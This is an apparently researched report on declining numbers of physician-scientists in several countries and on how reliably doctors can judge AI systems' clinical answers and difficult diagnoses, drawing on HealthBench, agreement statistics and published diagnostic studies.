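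The best evidence that such support works comes from career development awards. The 2014 working group reported that 44.1% of MDs who had received such an award or help with loans succeeded when they first applied for a research project grant, compared with 9.2% of other MDs. Much of that gap must reflect selection, because NIH gives the awards to its most promising applicants. Garrison and Ley cite a fairer comparison, in which Nikaj and Lund matched award holders with similar applicants who had been turned down. The award holders were 24.1% more likely to win an independent grant later.

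The academy plans to produce a national framework for mentorship, a podcast series for trainees, recommendations on financing for NIH and industry, and a model for cooperation between sectors, but not a regular count of physician-scientists. The 2014 working group asked NIH to publish such data continuously, and NIH built an online dashboard, but Garrison and Ley found in 2022 that it was no longer active. NIH's new figures by degree cover only first-time recipients, so they show how many physicians begin independent research each year, but not how many are still doing it.

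## Clinician researchers outside the United States

The United Kingdom and Japan have counted their research doctors for decades, and both show much the same pattern as the United States. The number of research doctors has held steady or fallen slowly, their share of all doctors has shrunk, and fewer of them are young. Evidence from other countries is much thinner, and some have no usable count.

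### The United Kingdom

UK medical schools employ doctors, known as clinical academics, who combine clinical work with teaching and research. The Medical Schools Council, which represents the schools, counts them every year in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people in half-time posts count as one. The total fell 2% in 13 years, from 3,167 in July 2012 (Medical Schools Council, *Staffing levels of medical clinical academics in UK medical schools (July 2012)*, 2013) to 3,105 in 2025 (Medical Schools Council, *Early-career clinical academic numbers fall sharply as workforce pipeline faces mounting challenges*, 2026).

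Most of the decline in clinical academic numbers since 2000 happened before 2010. National Health Executive's *MSC warns of sharply declining clinical academic numbers* (2017) reports that the total had fallen by 14.3% since 2000 but by only 4.2% since 2010.

Full-time equivalent (FTE) figures understate the number of people. In 2015, 3,417 doctors made up 3,103 FTE, according to the Medical Schools Council's *Staffing levels of medical clinical academics in UK medical schools (July 2015)* (2016). Part-time working has since reached its highest recorded level, so the number of people may have risen while the FTE total stayed flat. The number of people is the figure needed for recruiting judges, because a half-time professor can judge an answer as well as a full-time one.

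Clinical academics made up 4.7% of consultants, the senior specialists in the National Health Service (NHS), in 2009 and 3.2% in 2025. Growth in the number of other consultants probably explains most of this fall. A 47% increase in the total number of consultants would produce the same fall even if the number of academics had not changed. The share is lower in some specialties. Between 2006 and 2025 it fell from 6.1% to 2.2% in pathology, from 5.3% to 2.6% in paediatrics, and from 3.5% to 1.7% in obstetrics and gynaecology. These specialties would supply many of the judges for research questions about a child with a metabolic disease or a pregnant woman on dialysis.

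The group is also ageing. Doctors over 55 made up 36.4% of the 2025 total, or about 1,130 FTE, while there were only 105 FTE under 36. A year earlier there had been 140 FTE under 36, already 28.8% fewer than in 2015, according to the Medical Schools Council's *Urgent intervention needed to address decline in clinical academics* (2025). The number under 36 has therefore fallen by nearly half in ten years.

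The doctors' union, the BMA (2026), said that the UK had "lost a quarter of early-career doctors working as medical academics" in a year. This group shrank by 35 FTE because too few newcomers replaced the doctors who left or turned 36, so the fall does not mean that 35 people gave up research. Katie Petty-Saphon, the council's chief executive, said that retirements continue to outpace new entrants. The total still rose by 15 FTE that year, so she may have been describing a longer trend, or existing staff may have increased their hours.

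The council's 2025 release gives 63.7% as the share of professors who were over 55 in 2024, but its 2026 release gives 63.7% as professors' share of all clinical academic FTE in the same year. The two figures can't both be right, because professors over 55 would then make up about 41% of the total, yet only 35% of all clinical academics were over 55.

In response, the Office for the Strategic Co-ordination of Health Research (OSCHR) asked the Medical Research Council to investigate. *Clinical researchers in the United Kingdom* (2025) reports 6% fewer medically trained researchers in 2022 than in 2012, and 24% fewer at senior lecturer level, the middle of the academic career. If the 6% refers to full-time equivalents, the total was about 2,980 in 2022 and has since recovered by about 4%. Comparing 2012 with 2025 would have shown a much smaller fall.

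The group behind the report warned that if the UK failed to act, it would probably not recover within a generation, because training takes so long. It added that the NHS's workforce plan aims to double the supply of clinicians but makes no provision for more academics. The report assigns actions and deadlines to named organisations. The Academy of Medical Sciences backed the call for urgent action in *New report sets out path to strengthen UK's clinical research workforce*. Medical bodies have also set up the Clinical Academic Training & Careers Hub to advise doctors on getting into research.

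### Japan

Japan has better data on research doctors than most countries because its health ministry surveys all doctors every two years, and about 90% respond. Ishikawa (2019), in *Distribution and retention trends of physician-scientists in Japan*, used the individual survey records to count doctors by workplace, including staff and graduate students at academic institutions who do no clinical work, and staff at research institutions.

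| Year | Doctors in research posts | Share of all doctors | Aged under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 4,930 | 2.1% | 2,207 |
| 2006 | 5,319 | 1.9% | 1,671 |
| 2016 | 5,212 | 1.6% | 1,168 |
| 2024 | 4,769 | 1.4% | 1,101 |

The figures up to 2016 are Ishikawa's. The 2024 figures are the sum of three categories in the official count by Japan's health ministry (MHLW) that appear to match Ishikawa's definition, with ages from the ministry's statistical tables. The total has fallen by 10% since 2006. The number of doctors under 40 halved between 1996 and 2024, with most of the fall occurring by 2016.

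Ishikawa attributes part of the decline in young researchers to a 2004 reform that made two years of clinical training compulsory for all medical graduates in Japan. Many graduates then chose to train outside university hospitals, whose share of trainees fell from 72.5% to 44.7% in a single year. As a result, fewer young doctors worked alongside researchers. The reform can't be the whole explanation, since the decline continued after the first graduates had finished the new training. Ishikawa also mentions cuts in research budgets and posts.

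Counting by workplace leaves out many doctors who do research, because it excludes the 26,419 doctors on the clinical teaching staff of university hospitals and the 4,357 who are clinical graduate students there. It would probably leave out a cardiologist who spends most of her week on research in a university hospital, but it would count a doctor who teaches anatomy and does little research. Many of the doctors it does count would also make poor judges of a difficult diagnosis, since 51.1% held no specialist certificate in 2016.

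Japanese doctors often leave research posts after a few years. Ishikawa estimates that 75.5% stay from one year to the next, but the paper's own counts suggest about 81%, because 3,243 of the 4,998 doctors in research posts in 2014 were still in one in 2016. Of the 4,285 doctors in research posts in 2006 whom Ishikawa could trace in the 2016 survey, 2,023 were still in research. Most of the others had moved to hospitals and clinics. Japan therefore has thousands of doctors who once worked in research and now treat patients. Some could probably still judge a research proposal, though others left as graduate students and may never have led a study.

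A doctorate is a poor indicator of whether a Japanese doctor does research. 全国医学部長病院長会議's *大学・大学病院の魅力向上・人材確保のための調査・研究* (2025), a study by the national council of medical school deans and hospital directors, found that 4,308 people entered medical doctoral courses in 2024. About 2,830 of them held a medical licence, and roughly two thirds of all entrants worked alongside their studies. If about 2,830 doctors start a doctorate each year but only 1,101 doctors under 40 hold research posts, most must go on to clinical careers. Combined MD-PhD courses, which the government has funded since about 2012, took in 246 people in 2017 and 247 in 2024.

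### Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Evidence on Australia's trend comes mainly from Caroline Traill and colleagues' study of 303 doctors with PhDs, as reported in *Australian clinician researchers an endangered but not dying breed*, an article on the medical news site the limbic. Between 1989 and 2008, the number of PhDs that one university's medical school awarded to clinicians grew 2.4-fold, while the number awarded to people without medical degrees grew tenfold. Over the same period, the share of National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) grants that physicians led fell from 29% to 21%, while the council's total funding rose about tenfold.

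The falling share shows only that projects led by other scientists increased faster than those led by physicians. Garrison and Ley describe it as a steep decline in the number of physician-led projects, but that number probably rose. If the NHMRC had given out 100 grants at the start and 200 at the end, physicians would have led 29 and then 42. Their number would have fallen only if the total had grown by less than 38%. The NHMRC had ten times as much money by the end, so the total probably grew by more than that, even allowing for inflation and larger grants.

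Less is known about the years since 2008. *What will it take*, a 2017 paper on Australian medical students' views of research careers, says Australia had no equivalent of the MD-PhD programmes that the US government funds. The Australian government's 2026 workforce projections leave out full-time researchers.

Canada held a national consensus conference after support for physician-scientists had diminished. According to Garrison and Ley, it aimed to recommend more training and more help for doctors starting research careers. *What will it take* mentions cuts to the clinician-scientist training programme run by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the federal funder. Neither source gives the number of Canadian doctors in research, and no later national count is readily available.

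New Zealand's Health Research Council has announced that it will prioritize 2026 project grants that help develop clinician-researchers. *Is a clinician-researcher career viable in New Zealand*, an article in the country's medical journal, gives the short answer "No" for doctors who want to do continuous, publicly funded clinical research of their own design.

### Germany, China and the effect of promotion rules

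No official or peer-reviewed count of doctors in research is readily available for Germany or China. Counting doctorates would not give this number for Germany, because many doctors there earn the *Dr. med.* with a thesis they wrote as medical students.

Counting doctors who publish research papers is a poor way to estimate the number of clinician researchers in China, because hospitals there have long considered publications when deciding whom to promote.

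Suppose a hospital has 1,000 doctors, 50 of whom run studies and publish the results. It then starts requiring a paper from the past five years for promotion. Over the next five years, 200 of the other doctors apply for promotion, and each gets a paper. Some describe an unusual patient, some supply data for a colleague's study and become co-authors, and a few pay a company to write one. The hospital now has 250 publishing doctors, but still only 50 who run studies. If it later dropped the requirement, the number of publishing doctors would fall sharply even if all 50 researchers stayed.

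The rule might turn a few doctors into real researchers, because some will find they enjoy the work. It could also take time from the original 50, whose colleagues now want to join their projects. The number of authors doesn't measure either effect. A more useful count would include only doctors who have led multiple studies over several years, though even that would be unreliable if hospitals rewarded lead authorship.

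### Singapore

Ivy Ng of SingHealth, one of Singapore's public healthcare groups, told the National Academy of Medicine workshop that the proportion of physician-scientists had risen from 1% to 10%. The workshop summary doesn't give the years or make clear whether the figures cover SingHealth's doctors or all doctors in Singapore. SingHealth's doctors seem more likely, since she was describing its partnership with Duke-NUS Medical School, which opened after a 2005 agreement with Duke University.

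Ng credited the joint leadership teams that the hospitals and the medical school set up, the incentives they tied to measures of academic performance, and the training posts they created for clinician-scientists. She said fewer doctors now leave for private practice, although funding remains a problem.

A real increase is plausible, because a small country can hire researchers and build a medical school around them. But the size of the increase also depends on who counts as a physician-scientist. In the United States, 1.3% of doctors qualify if research must be their main activity and 14% if any research time is enough, so a change of definition alone could produce a tenfold rise. Incentives tied to academic performance could also have led more doctors to describe themselves as researchers or put their names on papers. To rule this out, SingHealth would need to publish how many physician-scientists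 it had at the start and end of the period, using the same definition for both.

### Which figures can be compared with the American ones

Japan's 1.4% in 2024 is close to the US figure of 1.3% in 2020, but this is partly luck, because the US figure is based on doctors' main activity and Ishikawa's definition is based on where they work. Japan's share would probably be higher if it included university hospital doctors who mainly do research, and lower if it excluded doctors who mainly teach. The two figures still suggest that a similarly small share of doctors in both countries have research as their main job.

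The UK's figures are harder to compare with the American ones. Clinical academics make up 3.2% of consultants, 0.9% of hospital doctors below that level and 0.7% of general practitioners, so their share of all doctors is between 0.7% and 3.2%. The American figure of 1.3% is within that range, but a clinical academic may spend more time teaching or treating patients than doing research. The closest American group by employer is full-time medical school faculty. Their number equals about 15% of active physicians, but many of them do little or no research.

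Trends are safer to compare across countries than totals, because each country's definition of a research doctor has stayed roughly the same over time. The number of research doctors fell by 9% in the United States between 2011 and 2020, by 10% in Japan between 2006 and 2024, and by 2% in the UK between 2012 and 2025. The periods differ and the UK figure is in full-time equivalents, so ranking these declines means little, but none of the three countries had a collapse or lasting growth.

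The share of NIH investigators who have a medical degree barely changed between 1992 and 2017. In Australia's grant figures, physicians seem to have lost ground to other scientists during a period when American physicians did not.

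## How reliably physicians judge routine clinical answers

Most practicing doctors can judge a routine clinical answer about as well as their colleagues, but two doctors who check the same answer against the same criterion disagree more than a fifth of the time. The best AI systems also now write better answers than doctors on several tests, so a doctor judging them often has to find faults in an answer that is better than the one they would have written.

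Much of the evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in May 2025 to test medical AI (Arora et al.). Other researchers have since reanalysed the data.

### How OpenAI built HealthBench

OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI chose these doctors, so they are not a random sample of the world's 15 million doctors.

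According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for LLMs, doctors listed situations worth testing, and an LLM pipeline used them to generate most of the test's conversations. OpenAI filtered out irrelevant, unrealistic or inconsistent conversations, and doctors then wrote a rubric for each one that remained. The finished test has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 rubric criteria, or roughly ten per conversation.

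Many of the questions are ones a generalist would see. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, used an LLM to sort 3,667 of the conversations by specialty, and it put 41% in family or internal medicine and 11.5% in emergency medicine.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Suppose someone with a sore throat asks whether to take antibiotics, and the rubric has four criteria:

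- The answer explains that most sore throats clear up without antibiotics (+7).
- It lists warning signs that need urgent care (+5).
- It asks how long the symptoms have lasted (+3).
- It suggests taking antibiotics left over from an earlier illness (−8).

An answer that meets the first, second and fourth criteria earns 4 of 15 possible points, or 27%. If the doctor who wrote the rubric had set the penalty at −4, the same answer would score 53%. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, argues that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting one criterion above another.

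### How often the doctors agreed

OpenAI measured agreement on 34 criteria that several doctors had validated, such as whether an answer sends someone to emergency care when they need it. In this exercise, 186 of the doctors gave 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, and 94% of the answer-criterion pairs had exactly two judges. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs, ranging from 19% for criteria on expressing uncertainty to 30% for criteria on asking for missing information. Agreement on the other 48,000 criteria could be lower, because they did not go through the same validation.

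Raw agreement of about 77% overstates how well the doctors did, because two judges who mark most criteria as met will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The table shows 1,000 verdicts by two imaginary doctors who agree, and mark criteria as met, about as often as the doctors in HealthBench.

| | Doctor B: met | Doctor B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: met | 657 | 113 |
| Doctor A: not met | 113 | 117 |

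The doctors agree on 774 of 1,000 verdicts, 657 "met" and 117 "not met". Each doctor marks 77% as met, so if they had given those verdicts at random, they would have agreed on "met" about 593 times (0.77 × 0.77) and on "not met" about 53 times (0.23 × 0.23), or 646 times in total. Kappa is the number of agreements beyond chance divided by the maximum possible beyond chance: (774 − 646) ÷ (1,000 − 646) = 0.36. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

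Similar rates of raw agreement can give very different kappas. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two Japanese doctors check an answer to each one. The doctors agreed 75.6% of the time, slightly less often than the HealthBench doctors, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51. Their verdicts must have been more evenly divided between "met" and "not met", which makes agreement by chance less likely.

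Kappa is misleading when nearly every answer gets the same mark, because it can be low even if judges usually agree. In one part of *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of judges gave identical scores 97% of the time but had a kappa of −0.01. Two physicians in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) gave identical ratings 83% to 87% of the time, with kappas between 0.00 and 0.18. A developer therefore needs the agreement rate, the kappa and the share of answers that passed.

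### Automated graders and doctors

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gives the verdicts when developers run HealthBench. Arora and colleagues compared its verdicts with the doctors' using macro-F1, which averages separate scores for agreement on "met" and on "not met". The imaginary doctors above would score 0.85 on "met" and 0.51 on "not met", for an average of 0.68. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against the doctors, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation.

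In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues had ten doctors mark LLM answers to 3,800 questions from medical students' flashcards. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of doctors who graded the same answers to Chinese clinical cases. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, three doctors who had not helped write the rubrics checked the automated grader.

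| Evaluation | Doctors judging | Agreement between doctors | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 186 | 77% raw; macro-F1 0.57–0.73 by theme | Macro-F1 0.71 |
| Philipp and colleagues | 10 | 84% raw; kappa 0.61 | Kappa 0.69, against 0.71 for a doctor compared with the rest of the panel |
| *ClinConsensus* | 90 and 45 | Macro-F1 0.77 between the groups | Not compared here |
| *JHealthBench-L* | 2 per conversation | 76% raw; kappa 0.51 | Kappa 0.70 |
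| *An evidence-traceable benchmark* | 3 | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.86 |

Some of these comparisons overstate how well the AI grader does relative to doctors. In *JHealthBench-L*, the doctors' 0.51 compares one doctor with another, while the grader's 0.70 compares it with verdicts that a further review had corrected. Corrected verdicts contain fewer errors, so any competent grader would match them better. Philipp and colleagues made a fairer comparison by comparing each doctor in turn with the majority of the other nine. On that basis, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was about as close to the panel as a typical doctor.

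The German doctors also had an easier job than most judges, because they could see a reference answer while they marked. Philipp and colleagues had five LLMs mark their own answers, and four of them passed those answers more often than unrelated LLMs did, by 8 to 16 percentage points.

### Whether doctors can improve the answers

OpenAI also tested whether doctors could write better answers than its models. Doctors improved the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, and doctors who wrote without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, doctors could no longer improve on the newest models' answers, and answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors' own.

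In 2026, OpenAI followed this with HealthBench Professional, which covers questions that clinicians ask at work. It has 525 tasks, with contributions from 190 physicians in 50 countries. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals.

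OpenAI wrote both tests and scored its own models on them. But about a third of the tasks in the second test came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included 3.5 times as many of the hardest conversations as random selection would have. Those choices should have lowered the models' scores more than the doctors'.

A more serious objection is that rubrics give more points to long, complete answers, which doctors rarely write. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors answering patients' questions wrote an average of 90 characters without AI and 335 when they edited an AI draft, though they often tried to shorten the drafts. An edit that makes an answer easier to read can lower its score if it removes something on the rubric, so doctors may have improved the 2025 answers in ways that HealthBench didn't measure. Length is a weaker explanation for the second test,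 because its score adjusts for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so a doctor who can't improve an answer may still spot a mistake in it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 dermatology doctors each answer 16 questions alone, then see an AI system's answer with its sources and revise their own if they wished. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

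By the study's counts, the AI system was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by accepting all its answers. In 219 cases, only the doctor's first answer or only the AI's was right, and the AI was right in 171 of them. A judge who marked the AI's answer wrong whenever it differed from their own would therefore have been mistaken in most of these cases.

Developers need judges for the other 48 cases, in which the doctors had been right and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a wrong answer with a plausible citation can mislead even a specialist. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from a randomised study by Jabbour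 and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate even when the AI showed visual explanations.

Chanda and colleagues tested a system that ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is weaker than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model would give wrong answers less often, so judges would need to read more answers to find each wrong one.

### How much the choice of doctor matters

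Which doctor gave the verdict mattered little in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that differences in doctors' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors barely changed the disagreement rate. Doctors judging questions in their own specialty agreed no more than others did, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each doctor's specialty from the questions that doctor had judged, so they could have missed a real effect.

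*ClinConsensus* compared a group of 80 residents and 10 fully trained doctors with a group of 45 fully trained doctors, some of them senior. Each group gave 82,500 verdicts on the same answers, and the two groups agreed at least as closely as the HealthBench doctors agreed with one another. This suggests that doctors still in training can apply a rubric for many questions, but it doesn't show which group was right when they disagreed.

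A rubric makes judging easier because someone has already decided what a good answer contains. Without one, a judge has to notice what is missing, and some doctors will know that they can't. Philipp and colleagues let doctors decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical doctor declined 2.7% of the time on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest, where a quarter of doctors declined more than 41% of the time. Most of the LLM graders almost never declined. The questions were exam-style, so even in textbook medicine, not every practising doctor can judge the answers.

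### Why doctors disagree

Some disagreement is error, as when a judge overlooks a sentence or misremembers a dose. Nobody knows how much, because no doctor in HealthBench judged the same answer twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists saw the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For borderline cases, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Checking whether an answer mentions a warning sign should be much easier than diagnosing a borderline biopsy.

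Another cause is that good practice differs between countries. In one conversation that Hisada, Orimo and colleagues adapted, a user has sudden chest pain. An AI system told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. The answer scored 0.51 on the original rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised it for not mentioning aspirin, and 0.84 on the Japanese version. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the original criterion on calling an ambulance, and 48 met the Japanese one.

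About a third of the 1,022 criteria in *JHealthBench-L* needed changes to suit Japanese healthcare. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, suggested a larger mismatch. It used an LLM to sort HealthBench's material and found that 82% of conversations but only 39% of criteria applied directly to Japan. The counts for the criteria categories add up to 5,000, which is the number of conversations, so the LLM seems to have classified each rubric as a whole. A single local detail could then have caused all ten or so criteria in a rubric to be classed as not directly applicable.

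National differences can't explain most of the disagreement, though, because doctors in Japan disagreed with each other about as often as doctors in HealthBench's international group did.

The third cause is vagueness, in either the criterion or the question. If the sore-throat answer mentions trouble breathing but not trouble swallowing, one doctor may decide that it "lists warning signs" and another that it doesn't. Borgohain and Mariathas compared conversations that doctors had labelled by type of uncertainty. Judges split on 28.0% of verdicts where the question lacked information or was ambiguous, but on 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. If the unclear questions had caused no more disagreement than the others, the overall rate in this sample would have been about 13% instead of 19%.

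Borgohain and Mariathas put more weight on the fact that these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Both figures can be true because unclear questions raise average disagreement a good deal, but the labels are little help in predicting which particular verdicts physicians will disagree on.

Rubrics can also be wrong. More than a third of the problems that reviewers corrected while making *JHealthBench-L* came from the original HealthBench. One criterion took 8 points off for correct first-aid advice, and one rubric both added 7 points and subtracted 10 for telling a patient to stop the same drug. HealthBench Professional seems to have fewer such errors. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared the benchmark's 985 clinical criteria with guidelines, using an LLM and manual checks. It found that the guidelines supported 881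 and contradicted 28.

### What more judges would cure

Adding judges mainly helps correct individual doctors' mistakes. If the 22.5% disagreement between pairs of doctors in HealthBench came entirely from independent mistakes, each doctor would be wrong on about 13% of verdicts. A majority of three would be wrong about 4.6% of the time, and a majority of five about 1.8%. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the disagreement has other causes and doctors with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

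Adding judges does not resolve disagreements that arise because medical practice differs between countries. If a panel has three doctors from Brazil and two from Japan, its majority will favour Brazilian practice, and so will the majority of a panel with six and four. A developer needs judges from the country where patients will use the system, or a separate rubric for each country.

Vague criteria need rewriting, even when many doctors judge each answer. Ten judges would show more clearly than two that doctors disagree about how to read a criterion, but the majority's reading would still be arbitrary. In the German study, when the first judges had not reached a majority on an answer, adding another doctor produced one 92% of the time. A third vote on a yes-or-no question always produces a majority unless someone abstains, so the 92% is little evidence that the verdicts were right.

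### Whether doctors lose skill by working with AI

Doctors who rely on AI at work might become worse at judging it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill, a study of colonoscopy in Poland.

Budzyń and colleagues published that study in August 2025. They studied four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did in the three months before AI was introduced with those the doctors did without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between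 the procedures.

Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suggested over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. In an article on The Hospitalist's website, Romańczyk and Budzyń told *GI & Hepatology News* that they had seen the fall in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the doctors averaged only about 34 unassisted procedures each in the second period, too few to measure an individual's decline reliably.

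The researchers did not assign periods at random, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could have lowered the detection rate. The study also covered only one country and one AI system, and it didn't include less experienced doctors, who might lose more skill or never acquire it.

Spotting a growth on a screen is also unlike checking a written answer. If the effect carries over, the risk is probably greatest for judges who read the AI's answer before forming their own. Developers can reduce it by asking judges to write down their own answer first, as Chanda and colleagues did, though many doctors in that study still abandoned correct answers. Recruiting doctors who don't use AI is becoming harder. An American Medical Association survey found that 72% of US doctors used it in clinical practice in 2026, up from 48% a year earlier.

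## Who can judge a difficult diagnosis

On published cases chosen for their difficulty, the best AI systems now name the right diagnosis more than twice as often as general physicians. Most doctors therefore can't judge an AI's diagnosis of a hard case by comparing it with their own. They can grade it fairly well once a biopsy, a genetic test or the course of the illness has revealed what was wrong. Developers need specialists mainly when no such evidence exists, or to check whether the reasoning behind a right answer was safe.

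### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis study

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 304 clinicopathological conference cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). In these conferences, a doctor reasons through a puzzling case in front of colleagues and then learns the answer, usually from a pathologist.

The Microsoft researchers turned each case into an exercise for a doctor or an AI system. The player starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. An LLM with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it. When a player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible fictional result, because "not available" would hint that the player was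 on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. They flagged eight as possible problems but concluded that none had given the diagnosis away.

Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, took part. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked on the 56 most recent cases and could not use search engines, LLMs or other online sources, which might have led them to the published answers. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and got 19.9% right, and the best of them got 41%.

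OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, diagnosed 78.6% of the 304 cases correctly. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one LLM play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth vetoes poor-value tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. With o3, this panel got 79.9% right and spent about $2,400 per patient on tests and visits, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. Running several panels and merging their answers raised accuracy to 85.5% and the cost to $7,184. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) publicised the 85.5% figure as "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

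In *AI vs doctors* (2025), Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy object that the study denied doctors the textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues they would normally consult, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues concede that generalists might refer such patients to specialists. They also note that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there.

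A peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, addresses part of the criticism. The doctors were allowed to use reference materials and diagnosed 36% of cases correctly, compared with 83% for MAI-DxO, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The reference materials probably account for some of the doctors' improvement from 19.9%, though other changes between the two versions may have helped. MAI-DxO also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

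The comparison still left out specialists. VirasoroVirtual's *La IA de Microsoft acertó el 83% de casos médicos complejos* (2026) reports that the researchers acknowledge this limitation, since specialists or teams usually handle cases this complex. A difficult diagnosis is by definition one that most doctors outside the relevant specialty get wrong, so the generalists' score of 36% is not surprising. How a cancer specialist would do on the cancer cases remains unknown.

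### Brodeur and colleagues' study of reasoning models

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of their experiments compared the model with doctors' scores from earlier studies. On 143 NEJM conference cases, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis among its possibilities 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. Unlike the players in Microsoft's test, it received all the case information at once.

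Their most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished training) listed possible diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

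The model did better at every point, but its lead over the stronger doctor shrank from about 12 percentage points on arrival to 3 on admission. More information seems to help doctors catch up, so a judge who reads the full record is in a much better position than one who sees only the arrival note.

The graders rarely guessed the source of a list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%, so nearly all of that grader's guesses were right. The blinding worked well overall, but something in the text probably revealed the source of a minority of lists.

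The doctors and the model worked only from text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see how ill a patient looks. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency doctors often have to decide where a patient should go and what to do at once, and may name the disease later. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

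Critics have also questioned the study's largest gap, which was on five cases about how to manage a patient. o1-preview had a median score of 89% on these cases, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this difference can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than doctors. Five cases are very few, and a scoring scheme that gives points for each step mentioned favours whoever lists the most steps.

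A third study, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), used more ordinary cases. The clinical AI system Doctorina, four LLMs and a group of physicians diagnosed 150 primary-care cases. The physicians' first choice was right in 63.9% of the simplest cases and 36.7% of the most complex, while Doctorina stayed around 80% at every level of complexity. The most complex group had only 15 cases, and the study could not rule out that the gap was the same at every level.

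| Study | Cases | Doctors | Doctors right | AI system right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | NEJM conference cases | 21 generalists without outside help | 19.9% | 79.9% (MAI-DxO with o3) |
| *Science* version, from UA.News | NEJM conference cases | Generalists with reference materials | 36% | 83% (MAI-DxO) |
| Brodeur and colleagues, on arrival | 76 emergency patients | 2 attending physicians | 50.0% and 55.3% | 67.1% (o1) |
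| Brodeur and colleagues, after the emergency doctor's assessment | The same 76 | The same 2 | 52.6% and 61.8% | 72.4% (o1) |
| Brodeur and colleagues, on admission | The same 76 | The same 2 | 69.7% and 78.9% | 81.6% (o1) |
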